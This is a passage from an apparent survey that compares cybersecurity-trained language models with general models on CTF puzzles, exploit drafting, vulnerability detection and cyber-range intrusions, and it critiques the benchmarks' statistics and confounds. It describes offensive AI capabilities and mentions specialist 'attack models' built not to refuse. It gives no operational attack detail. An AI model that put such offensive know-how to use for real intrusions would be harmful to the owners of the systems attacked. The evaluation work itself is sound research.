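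The overall scores look close partly because the high-school puzzles in InterCode-CTF dominate them. These puzzles account for 75 of the 108 tasks Cyber-Zero-32B solved, and every model except the base solved between 81% and 87% of the set. On Cybench, each specialist solved 7 tasks, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 11 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 12. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so gaps of that size could still be due to chance.

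Cyber-Zero-32B's 3-point overall lead over DeepSeek-V3 is less than one standard error, so the two are best treated as about equal. This is less surprising given that DeepSeek-V3 wrote all of Cyber-Zero's training transcripts and some of CTF-Dojo's. Matching DeepSeek-V3 is still useful, because Cyber-Zero-32B has about a twentieth as many parameters and is much cheaper to run. Cyber-Zero reports costs, for solved tasks only, of $0.59 for Cyber-Zero-32B, $2.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and $44.44 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

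The cost comparison reports a different score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 43.3% instead of 39.0%. Both papers used the same harness, so a gap of a few points between two models in either paper deserves some suspicion.

### What the transcripts taught

Some of the gain probably came from the models getting stuck repeating actions less often, which would help them solve more puzzles even if they had learned nothing about security. Training cut the share of completed runs in which Qwen3-32B repeated the same action three times in a row from 17.4% to 7.4%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 46.4% to 19.2%.

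The harness may also have favored the specialists. Zhuo and colleagues wrote the Cyber-Zero transcripts in the format of a security harness called EnIGMA, then tested every model in an improved version of it. Only the specialists had been trained on the commands and layout used in the test. Running them in an unfamiliar harness would show how much this mattered.

General practice as an agent doesn't seem to be enough, though. SWE-agent-LM-32B, which its developers had trained to fix software bugs, solved 12.7% of the tasks, compared with 23.2% for a general model of the same size and family. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a later study of newer security-trained models, reports that the effect of extra coding training on CTF scores ranged from a substantial loss to a clear gain.

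The team also let the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models try each task up to five times, and the fine-tuned versions stayed ahead of the base models throughout. This suggests that the training did more than make first guesses more reliable, since the base models should otherwise have caught up with more attempts. Five attempts is not many, though, and the base models might still catch up at fifty.

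Both projects trained models only to imitate successful transcripts. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on a single kind of task, gaining administrator rights on a Linux machine. Ten of the twelve test scenarios involve families of flaws that also appear in the training, so the result provides little evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar ones.

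### Knowing about attacks and carrying them out

General models did much better on CAIBench's security questions than in its live contests, which suggests that learning from thousands of solutions does not make a model good at finding new ones. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues measured a success rate of only 22% on robots and other physical systems.

Still, these scores don't measure the gap between knowledge and ability well. Guessing earns some points on a multiple-choice test and almost none in a contest, and the questions and contests may not be equally hard. Pairing a model with a suitable harness also changed results in the live contests by up to 2.6 times.

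Cyber-Zero contains a cleaner experiment on the same question. The team also generated transcripts in a single pass, which went fairly directly to the answer with few errors. Training Qwen3-14B on these cut its InterCode-CTF score from 60.4% to 34.1%. Training it instead on the back-and-forth transcripts, which include mistakes and show how to recover when a command fails, raised the score to 73.6%. A developer could easily train a specialist on many correct solutions and still make the model worse.

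### The alias models

Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that made CAIBench, also makes a family of specialist security models. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) tested the family on 33 Cybench tasks at pass@3. Each attempt could last up to 300 interactions and 245 minutes, with a spending limit of $40 per task. The company's first model, alias0, solved 18% of the tasks, alias1 solved 42%, and alias2 solved 76%.

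The paper's appendix gives results for 17 general models on the same tasks as the alias models, along with release dates, so readers can compare each alias model with the general models available when it came out. The opening chart shows only the alias models, which makes their results look like a benefit of specialization.

| Specialist | Released | Solved, of 33 | Best general model tested and already out | Solved, of 33 |
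|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 | May 2025 | 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 |
| alias1 | October 2025 | 14 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 |
| alias2 | January 2026 | 25 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 |
| alias2-mini | March 2026 | 16 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 |

No alias model led at its release. The three main models trailed by one or two tasks, which is well within chance, so the results don't show that they were worse. The alias models' scores closely tracked those of the general models. From alias1 to alias2 the specialist gained 11 tasks, and the best general model also gained 11 over roughly the same period.

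The jump from 42% to 76% is poor evidence that security training helps. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't say which base models they used or what data they trained on, so nobody outside the company can calculate the gain over the base model. If alias2 started from a much stronger base model than alias1, that difference could account for the whole jump.

Still, when alias2 came out, it had beaten every general model in the comparison except Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro solved 21 tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 16. The lead over GPT-5.2 is 2.4 standard errors, so it's probably not due to chance, but it may not reflect greater skill, because GPT-5.2 may have refused some tasks. The paper gives no refusal counts.

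The set is also small enough to produce odd results, such as Claude Opus 4.6 solving three fewer tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Only 33 tasks are reported, while CAIBench lists 38 Cybench tasks and the original Cybench has 40, so the choice of tasks could by itself change the order of the top three models.

The alias percentages can't be compared with those for Cyber-Zero-32B or CTF-Dojo-32B, which were tested on 40 tasks with no retries and a limit of 40 turns. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses different rules again, running 39 Cybench tasks three times each, averaging the results and allowing three submitted answers per run.

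### Exploits that nobody ran

A major strength of all the CTF results is that a program checks the flag. A 2026 Cisco study, *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, had no such check. In it, Chen, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to draft proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a flaw. The training data covered about 4,500 entries from the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. For each entry, the team had Kimi K2.5, a larger general model, rewrite a published exploit into a cleaner example with the reasoning spelled out.

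At test time, a model reads about a flaw and writes a draft. Another model, GPT-5.2, compares the draft with a human expert's exploit and grades it on eight criteria worth up to 26 points in total.

The headline result, an improvement of over 42.5% in exploit quality, comes from 46 flaws that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. The average grade on those rose from 6.58 to 9.38. The team also tested 22 path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to stay in. On those, the average grade fell from 13.53 to 10.18. Across all 68 flaws, the average grade rose about 9%, from 8.83 to 9.64.

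Chen and colleagues suggest that attacks of the first kind need long chains of reasoning, which the training taught, while path traversal relies more on recalling simple patterns. That may be right, but they also mention that badly configured training runs had the opposite effect, helping with path traversal and hurting performance on attacks of the first kind. Alternatively, the base model's path traversal grade may have been a fluke, since it beat the larger Qwen3-14B by 3.7 points on those flaws, which is more than the specialist lost.

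According to the paper, the specialist "rivals some proprietary models" when combined with a filter on its outputs. On the 46 code-running flaws, it beat two of the seven proprietary models tested, GPT-4o (from 2024) and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored only 4.10, most likely because it kept refusing; in the team's early trials, it turned down more than 82% of exploit requests. The other five scored between 11.03 and 16.96, with OpenAI's o3 highest.

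Even the 42.5% gain is weaker evidence than the same gain in working exploits would be, because a draft can earn a better grade without getting any closer to working. More than half of the improvement came from two criteria, avoiding harmful side effects and looking reproducible, and a draft can do well on both while missing its target. The criterion closest to whether an exploit would work is targeting accuracy, which covers whether the draft goes after the right flaw in the right way. The specialist's score on that criterion rose from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5, while o3 scored 2.99.

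Running an exploit also shows whether it works, which is hard to tell from reading the code. When an exploit fails, the cause is often a detail of the software version or configuration, which someone comparing two pieces of code can easily miss.

GPT-5.2 was both judge and contestant. It ranked itself second, behind o3, so it wasn't blindly favoring itself, but a milder bias would be hard to detect. Chen and colleagues had first tried o3 as the judge but found it inconsistent when the grading instructions grew long. They also discarded badly formatted or cut-off drafts, sampling up to ten times to get a usable one. The grades therefore cover only usable drafts, and a user who asks once may not get one.

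The grades have some value, since the judge scored the two largest general-purpose Qwen models well above the two smallest on the code-running flaws, as one would expect. But the team recommends that future work run the exploits and use a judge only for qualities that running them can't measure.

Automatic checks can also be wrong. CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the flawed version of a program but not the patched one. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) notes that this test rejects correct answers when the patch is incomplete, and that unrelated differences between the two versions can change the result. Anyone can find such an error by rerunning the input, whereas a grade based on judgment can only be checked against another judgment.

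### Whether the rivals were the frontier

For each study, the table gives the gain over the base model and the remaining gap to the best general model the makers tested. The Cyber-Zero row uses that paper's own, higher score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Specialist | Measure | Gain over base | Best general model tested | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero-32B | 323 CTF tasks | +11.4 points | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.9 points |
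| CTF-Dojo-32B | 323 CTF tasks | +11.6 points | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 points |
| alias2 | 33 Cybench tasks, pass@3 | Not published | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 points |
| Cisco's 8B model | Code-running flaws, grade out of 26 | +2.80 | o3 | 7.58 |
| Cisco's 8B model | Path traversal flaws, grade out of 26 | −3.35 | o3 | 8.35 |

Fine-tuning the two 32-billion-parameter models closed somewhat more than half of the performance gap between their base model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fine-tuning Cisco's much smaller model closed about a quarter of its gap with o3 on one type of flaw but widened the gap on the other.

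The CTF-Dojo paper uses the phrase "rivals frontier models" and gives DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as examples of frontier models, but neither was the strongest model in the paper's own results. The team didn't test Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more expensive model in the same family as Flash, which had been out since March 2025. The Cyber-Zero paper, from August 2025, calls o3 a frontier model and cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but has no results for any of the three.

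The published comparison left out newer models, so it probably understated the gap to the frontier. In the Alias Robotics tests, Claude Sonnet 4 solved only one more task than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-5, which came out in the same month as Cyber-Zero, solved nearly twice as many.

Chen and colleagues tested several of the strongest models generally available in early 2026, but not Claude Mythos Preview, which they describe as considerably more capable and leave for future work. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made the fairest comparison in this respect, since their appendix includes Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, all released within about two months of alias2. Of the specialists, alias2 also came closest to the top, but its base model is unknown, so it's impossible to say how much the security training contributed.

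Student-level puzzles have since become much less useful for comparing strong models. Macaulay and colleagues report that by February 2026, the best general models could solve nearly all the medium-to-hard challenges in a UK AI Security Institute test that drew on such puzzles.

General models may also be getting the same training as specialists. The developers of MiMo-V2.6, a general model, used reinforcement learning to teach it to reproduce real software flaws from a collection of tens of thousands of confirmed cases. A specialist built on a base like that would gain less from further security training, even if it scored higher than any of the models above.

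## Finding vulnerabilities in source code

The strongest case for specialized models comes from labeled-function tests, a simpler task than solving puzzles or writing exploits. The model reads one function (a self-contained block of code) and answers whether it is vulnerable. Usually it must also name the type of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue. The tester already knows the answers, mostly because the vulnerable functions come from past security fixes, so a program can score thousands of cases with little effort.

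Let TP be the number of vulnerable functions the model flags, FN the number it misses, FP the number of harmless functions it flags and TN the number it clears. The usual measures are:

- Recall, TP / (TP + FN): the share of vulnerable functions the model catches.
- Precision, TP / (TP + FP): the share of its alarms that are real.
- False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN): the share of harmless functions it flags.
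- F1, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): a combined score that is low if either precision or recall is low.

A model can raise its recall just by flagging more code. A model that flags every function has perfect recall, and if half the functions are vulnerable, its F1 is 0.67 even though it hasn't analyzed any of them.

### VulnLLM-R

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) built a 7-billion-parameter specialist model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, each analyzed every training sample eight times, and the team kept the shortest analyses that reached the right answer. Where every attempt failed, the team wrote guidance for that type of flaw and prompted the models again, which yielded about 30% more usable examples. The team then trained the small model to reproduce the analyses, first in full and then in condensed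 form.

VulnLLM-R was trained on about 13,000 samples in Python, C and C++, and tested on about 7,750, some of them in Java. It had a higher F1 than both of its teacher models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was also fast, averaging 362 tokens per answer.

The student model beats its teachers, so it must have gained something from the filtering and the written guidance. Some of that gain may be familiarity with the test, because the training and test samples come mostly from the same collections and went through the same cleaning. The Java result looks like better evidence because the model saw no Java in training, but all the Java samples come from Juliet, a collection whose C and C++ programs were in the training data.

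The general models in the comparison were also weaker than they could have been. The paper appeared in December 2025, four months after GPT-5, and o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both predate GPT-5. Nie and colleagues describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a non-reasoning model, so they seem to have left its optional reasoning mode off. The result still shows that a very small specialist could beat strong general models from earlier in 2025 on this task, whereas the 32-billion-parameter CTF specialists did not beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

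### SuperIntel's test on the same data

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, May 2026) compared a specialized model with newer rivals, testing six general models and SuperIntel's own defense model on a sample of the VulnLLM-R test data. The paper came from SuperIntel, a company that makes security models. It made the defense model by further training an 80-billion-parameter open model. A flaw counted as caught only if the model also named its exact type.

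The reported rates and counts imply 150 samples, of which 78 were vulnerable and 72 harmless:

| Model | Flaws caught, of 78 | False alarms, of 72 | Recall | False positive rate | F1 as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel defense model | 66 | 7 | 0.846 | 9.7% | 0.873 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 0.821 | 15.3% | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 0.897 | 27.8% | 0.811 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 0.910 | 36.1% | 0.774 |
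| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 0.923 | 43.1% | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 0.897 | 45.8% | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 0.744 | 33.3% | 0.705 |

The published F1 scores match the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting vulnerable code and one for spotting harmless code. The usual formula instead gives 0.874 for the specialist, 0.837 for Codex 5.3, 0.833 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.796 for Sonnet 4.6. The order stays the same, but models that raise many false alarms fare better under the usual formula.

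The specialist caught two more flaws than Codex 5.3 and raised four fewer false alarms. Its accuracy is 131 out of 150, against 125 for Codex, a difference of one standard error, so the two could easily be equally good. The evidence that the specialist has a lower false positive rate is much stronger against the other models. The gap is 2.9 standard errors with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.9 with Sonnet 4.6.

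GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning and answered in about a second, which is probably part of why it came last, while Codex 5.3 and the Claude models reasoned first. The specialist's makers also tried to test Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's safeguards blocked the runs as a possible security risk. The specialist therefore beat the strongest models they could run, but the comparison leaves out some stronger ones.

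Two other omissions matter more for judging specialization. Dahiya and colleagues give no score for the 80-billion-parameter base model, so readers can't tell how much the security training added. They also left out the VulnLLM-R model, even though they used its test data.

The specialist's clearer advantage is efficiency. It used 218 tokens per sample, compared with 572 for Codex 5.3 and 3,961 for Sonnet 4.6, and it runs on a single GPU. A company that wants to check every function in a large codebase without sending the code to an outside provider might choose it even if Codex were equally accurate.

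### False alarms in a real codebase

About half of the samples in SuperIntel's test are vulnerable, while in real code very few functions are. If a share π of functions is vulnerable, a model with recall r and false positive rate f has a precision of

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose 1% of functions are vulnerable. The specialist's precision is then

0.846 × 0.01 / (0.846 × 0.01 + 0.097 × 0.99) ≈ 8%,

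down from 90% on the test. Codex 5.3 falls to 5% and Sonnet 4.6 to 2%. In a project with 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, the specialist would catch about 85 flaws and raise about 960 false alarms. Sonnet 4.6 would catch 92 and raise about 4,260. For those seven extra flaws, somebody would have to review 3,300 more harmless functions.

The 1% figure is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. PrimeVul, a widely used collection of labeled functions, contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless ones, according to *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on another detection system. About 3% of the functions are therefore vulnerable, and at that rate the specialist's precision would be 21% and Sonnet's 6%.

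These numbers support the case for a cautious specialist, since at realistic shares of vulnerable code the false positive rate matters far more than a few points of recall. They also show that no model in the test was close to being usable alone. If 1% of samples were vulnerable, the specialist would need a false positive rate of about 0.9% for half its alarms to be real. A test with 72 harmless samples couldn't confirm a rate that low, because a model with no false alarms on them might still have a true rate of 4%.

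### Better judgment or just more caution

SuperIntel trained its defense model to answer "benign" when unsure, so it is hard to tell whether the model analyzes code better or just flags less. All the models got the same prompt, and a general model told to flag only clear cases might have flagged less code too.

A paired test can separate the two explanations. The tester shows the model a vulnerable function and its fixed version, and gives credit only if the model flags the first and clears the second. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran 68 models on such pairs. They calculated a net score, which is the share of pairs a model gets right minus the share where it flags only the fixed version. A model that flags code at random averages zero, however often it flags.

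The F1 scores of seven large or widely used models across six benchmarks mostly tracked how often each model flagged both versions. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, 0.672, but flagged both versions in 82% of pairs. Its net score was 0.092, compared with 0.158 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.217 for Grok 4.3.

Seven small open models with security training did worse. Their net scores ranged from −0.03 to +0.04, so they could barely tell a flaw from its fix, if at all. Size doesn't fully explain this, because Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, scored about 0.1.

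*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) found a similar result for Linux kernel code. It fine-tuned three models on each of five common vulnerability datasets and tested the 15 resulting models on 834 samples of vulnerable and patched code. The best detection score was 52.1%, about two points above chance. Fine-tuning changed how readily a model labeled code vulnerable, but didn't make it better at telling vulnerable code from patched code.

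These results are bad for security fine-tuning, though perhaps only for training on labels without worked reasoning, which is what Zibaeirad and Vieira did. Nie and colleagues also got poor models when they trained on the original PrimeVul data, which they blamed on wrong labels and missing context. A version of VulnLLM-R trained without reasoning did worse than the final one. When Nie and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to call code harmless, probably because their scoring made that a safe answer. Training on clean data with checked reasoning may teach models more than training on labels alone.

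Paired tests also have problems. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite earlier work that found 20% to 71% of labels inaccurate in datasets of this kind, and other work showing that many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. A model given a single function may therefore lack the information needed to classify it correctly. Still, a paired score is much harder to raise by changing how often a model flags code. Dahiya and colleagues don't report one for their defense model.

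### Method against model in the web tests

The SuperIntel study also covers five web applications with 118 known flaws, which the models had to find without the source code. Dahiya and colleagues compared four set-ups, and the main counts for all four come from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent.

| Set-up | Flaws found, of 118 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 17 (14%) |
| With a browser and a web-testing tool | 36 (31%) |
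| With the same tools and a structured testing method | 83 (70%) |
| With the method written into a fixed program that also confirms each finding | 68 (58%) |

(The paper's abstract gives 4–8% and 10–19% for the first two set-ups, which doesn't match its own counts for the five applications.)

The structured method gives each type of flaw its own agent with a set procedure, such as keeping two users logged in and comparing what each can see. It more than doubled the number of flaws found, and Dahiya and colleagues conclude that "methodology, not scale, is the primary lever".

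But the method ran on a general model, so Claude Code's increase from 36 to 83 flaws is evidence for a specialized system and doesn't show whether security-trained weights help. The choice of model also mattered. With the same method, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 flaws, 35 fewer than Claude Code, and raised 45 false alarms, partly because it lost track of the procedure in long runs.

The paper still argues for security-specific models on two grounds, the first of which is refusals. GPT-5.4 refused legitimate testing in 2 or 3 of every 5 runs and couldn't reliably finish the structured procedure, so the team dropped it from that set-up. SuperIntel's attack model, a second specialist made from the same base, doesn't refuse. That is useful to testers, but it doesn't show greater skill. Much of the gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra with default safeguards also comes from refusals.

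The other argument is that general models rarely see systematic testing in their training data, because public write-ups usually record the attempt that worked and leave out the many that failed. Training on full records of the process could put the method into the weights. This is plausible and fits Cyber-Zero's finding that models learn more from transcripts with mistakes in them than from clean ones, but the study by Dahiya and colleagues doesn't show it. They say that SuperIntel's models find about as many flaws as Claude Code in the fixed program, which would make them no better. They also used the five test applications as training environments, so even a clear win there would be hard to interpret.

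### From single functions to whole projects

A labeled-function test skips most of the work of finding a flaw because somebody has already chosen the function. In a real project, the model has to find suspicious functions itself and gather any other code it needs. In a Linux kernel example from Zibaeirad and Vieira, a function looks correct until the reader checks a definition in another file, where a variable that should hold a count can only hold true or false.

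Nie and colleagues also tested this harder task. They ran VulnLLM-R, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on five projects from a competition held by DARPA, the US defense research agency, using a harness that supplies related code and lets the model request more. In one project, FreeRDP, Claude flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions (55%) and o3 wrongly flagged 1,057 (32%). The high false positive rates in labeled tests therefore seem to carry over to real projects.

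VulnLLM-R had the lowest false positive rate of the three and comparable recall. Its main weakness was on Nginx, a popular web server, where it missed flaws that depend on distant parts of the program. Nie and colleagues suspect that Nginx was in the general models' training data, because those models described code that was not in their input.

The scoring rule probably inflated the general models' scores. A flaw counted as found if the model flagged any function that the official fix changed, so a model that flags half the code will find many flaws by chance. On the other hand, only the specialist had trained in this harness, on transcripts made by o3. The agent later found 15 previously unknown flaws in current versions of five popular projects, which is good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter specialist can do useful work.

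Newer general models are more precise, but they miss many flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* describes a search of whole codebases for one type of flaw, in which an application lets one user reach another user's records. Claude Mythos had a precision of 80.0% and a recall of 13.9%. Among the 17 set-ups without a special harness for the task, Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall, at 38.2%. The general models in SuperIntel's labeled test had recalls between 74% and 92%. The two tests used different flaws and models, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that recall on labeled tests is a poor guide to how many flaws a model will find on its own.

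### Three models and one shared finding

If every model misses most flaws, it matters whether they miss the same ones. In November 2026 the security company Echo ran three general models, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3, on three widely used open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that all three had the same harness, code version and validation process. The models raised 446 findings, which Echo cut to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false positives, documented behavior and unreachable flaws.

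Of the 121 flaws, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three. On average each model found about 48, so a team using only one would typically have missed 60% of the total. In one case, according to Echo's researcher, cited in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026), GLM-5.3 never opened the part of a JavaScript package that contained the flaw, GPT-5.6 Sol read that code while looking for a different kind of attack, and Mythos found the flaw.

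The overlap on real flaws may be higher than one in 121. Echo tried to exploit only the 55 findings that the models had rated High or Critical. Of these, 31 held up at High severity, 11 did less damage than the model had claimed, and 13 didn't work at all. If many of the untested findings are also wrong, they lower the measured overlap, because two models are less likely to make the same mistake than to find the same flaw. GLM-5.3 also wrote the test exploits for all the models' findings, so some real flaws may have failed the test because it couldn't exploit them.

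A bigger problem is that each model ran only once per project. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by the security company Aikido in which ten models each tried 32 recent flaws three times, and results varied from run to run. A second run of Mythos might therefore have produced many new findings too. Echo's runs cost about $303 for Mythos, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3, so the useful comparison would be another Mythos run against thirteen runs of GLM-5.3.

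Other tests support the same conclusion but have their own weaknesses. SRLabs' *beyond fable* reports that four models found 53 categories of flaw in two codebases, with only two categories found by all four. But one model ran on only one codebase, which made full agreement impossible on the other, and SRLabs didn't validate the counts. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports similarly low agreement among commercial tools. Echo sells a product that runs several models, so it benefits from this conclusion.

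Low overlap makes a weaker model more valuable than its own score suggests. Suppose one model finds 38% of the flaws in a project and another finds 14%, as Opus 5 and Mythos did in Semgrep's test. If their misses are independent, together they find

1 − (1 − 0.38)(1 − 0.14) ≈ 47%.

A second model is useful only if it finds flaws that the first one misses. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in Echo's test, GLM-5.3 was the worst of the three models at judging what an attacker could exploit, yet it found validated flaws that neither of the others reported.

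A small specialist could be worth running beside a frontier model for the same reason, especially if it is cheap and raises few false alarms. But Echo tested no specialists, and security training doesn't guarantee that a specialist will miss different flaws than a general model does. VulnLLM-R was trained on the analyses of two general models, so it may miss some of the same flaws they do. SuperIntel's labeled test also contained flaws that every model missed, including the specialist.

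## Simulated network intrusions

Finding a flaw is only one step of an intrusion. The attacker must also exploit it, work out what the first machine can reach, and move toward whatever is worth stealing or controlling, often using information found several machines earlier. Cyber ranges test the whole process. General models now complete ranges that no independently built specialist seems to have attempted.

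### What a range adds to a puzzle

The UK's AI Security Institute started with public capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles and later built its own cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple, and had little of the monitoring that real defenders use. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines in four sections of a company network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

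Recovering from errors matters a lot on a range because the chance of failure accumulates over many steps. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps and never gets a second try. Its chance of finishing is 0.9³², or about 3%. If it notices each failure and tries once more, its chance at each step rises to 99% and its chance of finishing to 0.99³², or about 72%. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, so the actual chances would differ.

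It also explains why two models can score similarly on short tasks and very differently on long ones. On Irregular's short network-attack challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, but on its long scenarios Astra scored more than twice as high as Sol.

### Hackphyr and GPT-4

The earliest of these comparisons, *Hackphyr* (Rigaki, Catania and Garcia, 2024), is mostly of historical interest. The researchers fine-tuned Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on about 1,640 questions and answers, most of them generated by stronger models. The training taught it to read the state of a simulated network, write valid moves and choose useful ones. They then ran it in NetSecGame, where an agent starts on one machine and must find specific data and send it to a server outside the network.

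NetSecGame is a simplified simulation of a network intrusion in which the agent chooses among five kinds of move, such as scanning a network or exploiting a service. Every valid move succeeds, and the agent never has to write an exploit, so the game tests almost only planning. In some runs, a simulated defender ended the game if the agent repeated itself too much.

The table gives the share of games each agent won within 100 moves.

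| Agent | Small network | Larger network | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No defender** | | | |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Hackphyr | 94% | 89% | 50% |
| Zephyr-7B (base) | 30% | 24% | 2% |
| Random moves | 41% | 31% | 5% |
| **With defender** | | | |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 53% | 36% |
| Hackphyr | 60% | 44% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B (base) | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Random moves | 4% | 3% | 0% |

Hackphyr did far better than its base model. But with no defender, the base model did worse than random moves, so part of the gain probably came from learning the rules and the required format. Hackphyr had also trained on GPT-4's moves in the small network. With no defender, its gap behind GPT-4 widened from 6 points to 32 as the networks became less familiar and the shortest solution grew from five moves to eight.

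GPT-4's exact scores are less reliable than they look. Rigaki and colleagues describe 150 games per model, but no whole number of wins in 150 games gives the 82.35% and 36.36% they report for GPT-4 on three networks. Those percentages would match 14 wins in 17 games and 4 wins in 11. If the samples were that small, GPT-4's lead with the defender present could easily be due to chance.

A follow-up, *Building Adaptative and Transparent Cyber Agents with Local Language Models*, places Hackphyr inside a more elaborate decision-making system. It still uses the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and a simulated environment, so it doesn't update the comparison.

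### Pentest-R1 and xOffense

Tests of two later specialized models required them to run real commands. Both tests used AutoPenBench, a set of 33 tasks in which the agent must compromise a target machine. Twenty-two are teaching exercises, and 11 use publicly known flaws in real software. Testers can count completed tasks, in which the agent reaches the final goal, or completed subtasks, which are milestones along the way.

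In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They collected more than 500 expert walkthroughs and used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing the same commands as the expert. Then they trained it on live InterCode-CTF puzzles, with a reward for capturing the flag and small penalties for failed commands.

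In *xOffense*, Phung, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger Qwen3-32B on write-ups of over 1,000 practice machines and a public collection of security instructions. Their harness divides the work among agents for scouting, scanning and exploitation, and can look up procedures in a library.

| Model | Tested by | Whole tasks solved, of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentest-R1's base model | Kong and colleagues | 1 |
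| Pentest-R1 | Kong and colleagues | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Kong and colleagues | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Kong and colleagues | 6 |
| GPT-4o | Kong and colleagues | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kong and colleagues | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B (xOffense's base model) | Phung and colleagues | 10 |
| xOffense's fine-tuned model | Phung and colleagues | 24 |
| GPT-4o | Phung and colleagues | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B in the VulnBot harness | Phung and colleagues | 10 |
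| Llama 3.1 405B in the PentestGPT harness | Phung and colleagues | 3 |

(Kong and colleagues ran some models with and without explicit reasoning, and the table gives the better result.)

Both specialists clearly beat their base models. Two equally good models would produce a split as lopsided as Pentest-R1's 8 to 1 only about 3% of the time. xOffense's gain, from 10 tasks to 24, is 3.8 standard errors and is the largest over a base model of any specialist so far. On the 11 tasks with real flaws, its score rose from 3 to 6.

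The comparisons with general models are much less informative. Pentest-R1 is one task ahead of GPT-4o and one behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the three are indistinguishable. Kong and colleagues also seem to have gotten lower scores from the general models than other testers have. In their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 6 of 40 Cybench tasks in three attempts of 15 turns each. It solved 12 in the CTF-Dojo study, which allowed 40 turns. Pentest-R1 also solved 6, so its tie for first place on Cybench depends on the tight turn limit.

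The only proprietary model in xOffense's results is GPT-4o, from May 2024. The paper appeared in September 2025, after GPT-5, and a version dated April 2026 still includes no newer proprietary model. Scores also depend heavily on the harness. Llama 3.1 405B solved 10 tasks in one harness and 3 in another, and Qwen3-32B, before any security training, solved 4 in Kong's tests and 10 in Phung's. If GPT-4o didn't run in xOffense's own harness, its 17-task deficit is weak evidence of how the two models compare.

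The two papers' results differ on whether imitation is enough. When Kong and colleagues only fine-tuned their model to imitate the walkthroughs, it still solved just one task. Either stage of reinforcement learning alone raised the total to 3, and both together raised it to 8. Yet Phung and colleagues got their 14-task gain from imitation. One possible reason is that their harness handles much of the planning, so the model mainly has to write the next command, which is easier to learn from examples. Their larger base model may also have helped.

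The training data may also have leaked answers to the benchmarks. Both teams trained on walkthroughs of practice machines, and xOffense's second benchmark consists of such machines. Phung and colleagues say they kept the training data separate from the benchmarks. That removes direct answers, but the walkthroughs probably still cover the same well-known flaws, which appear in many exercises.

### Whole tasks and subtasks

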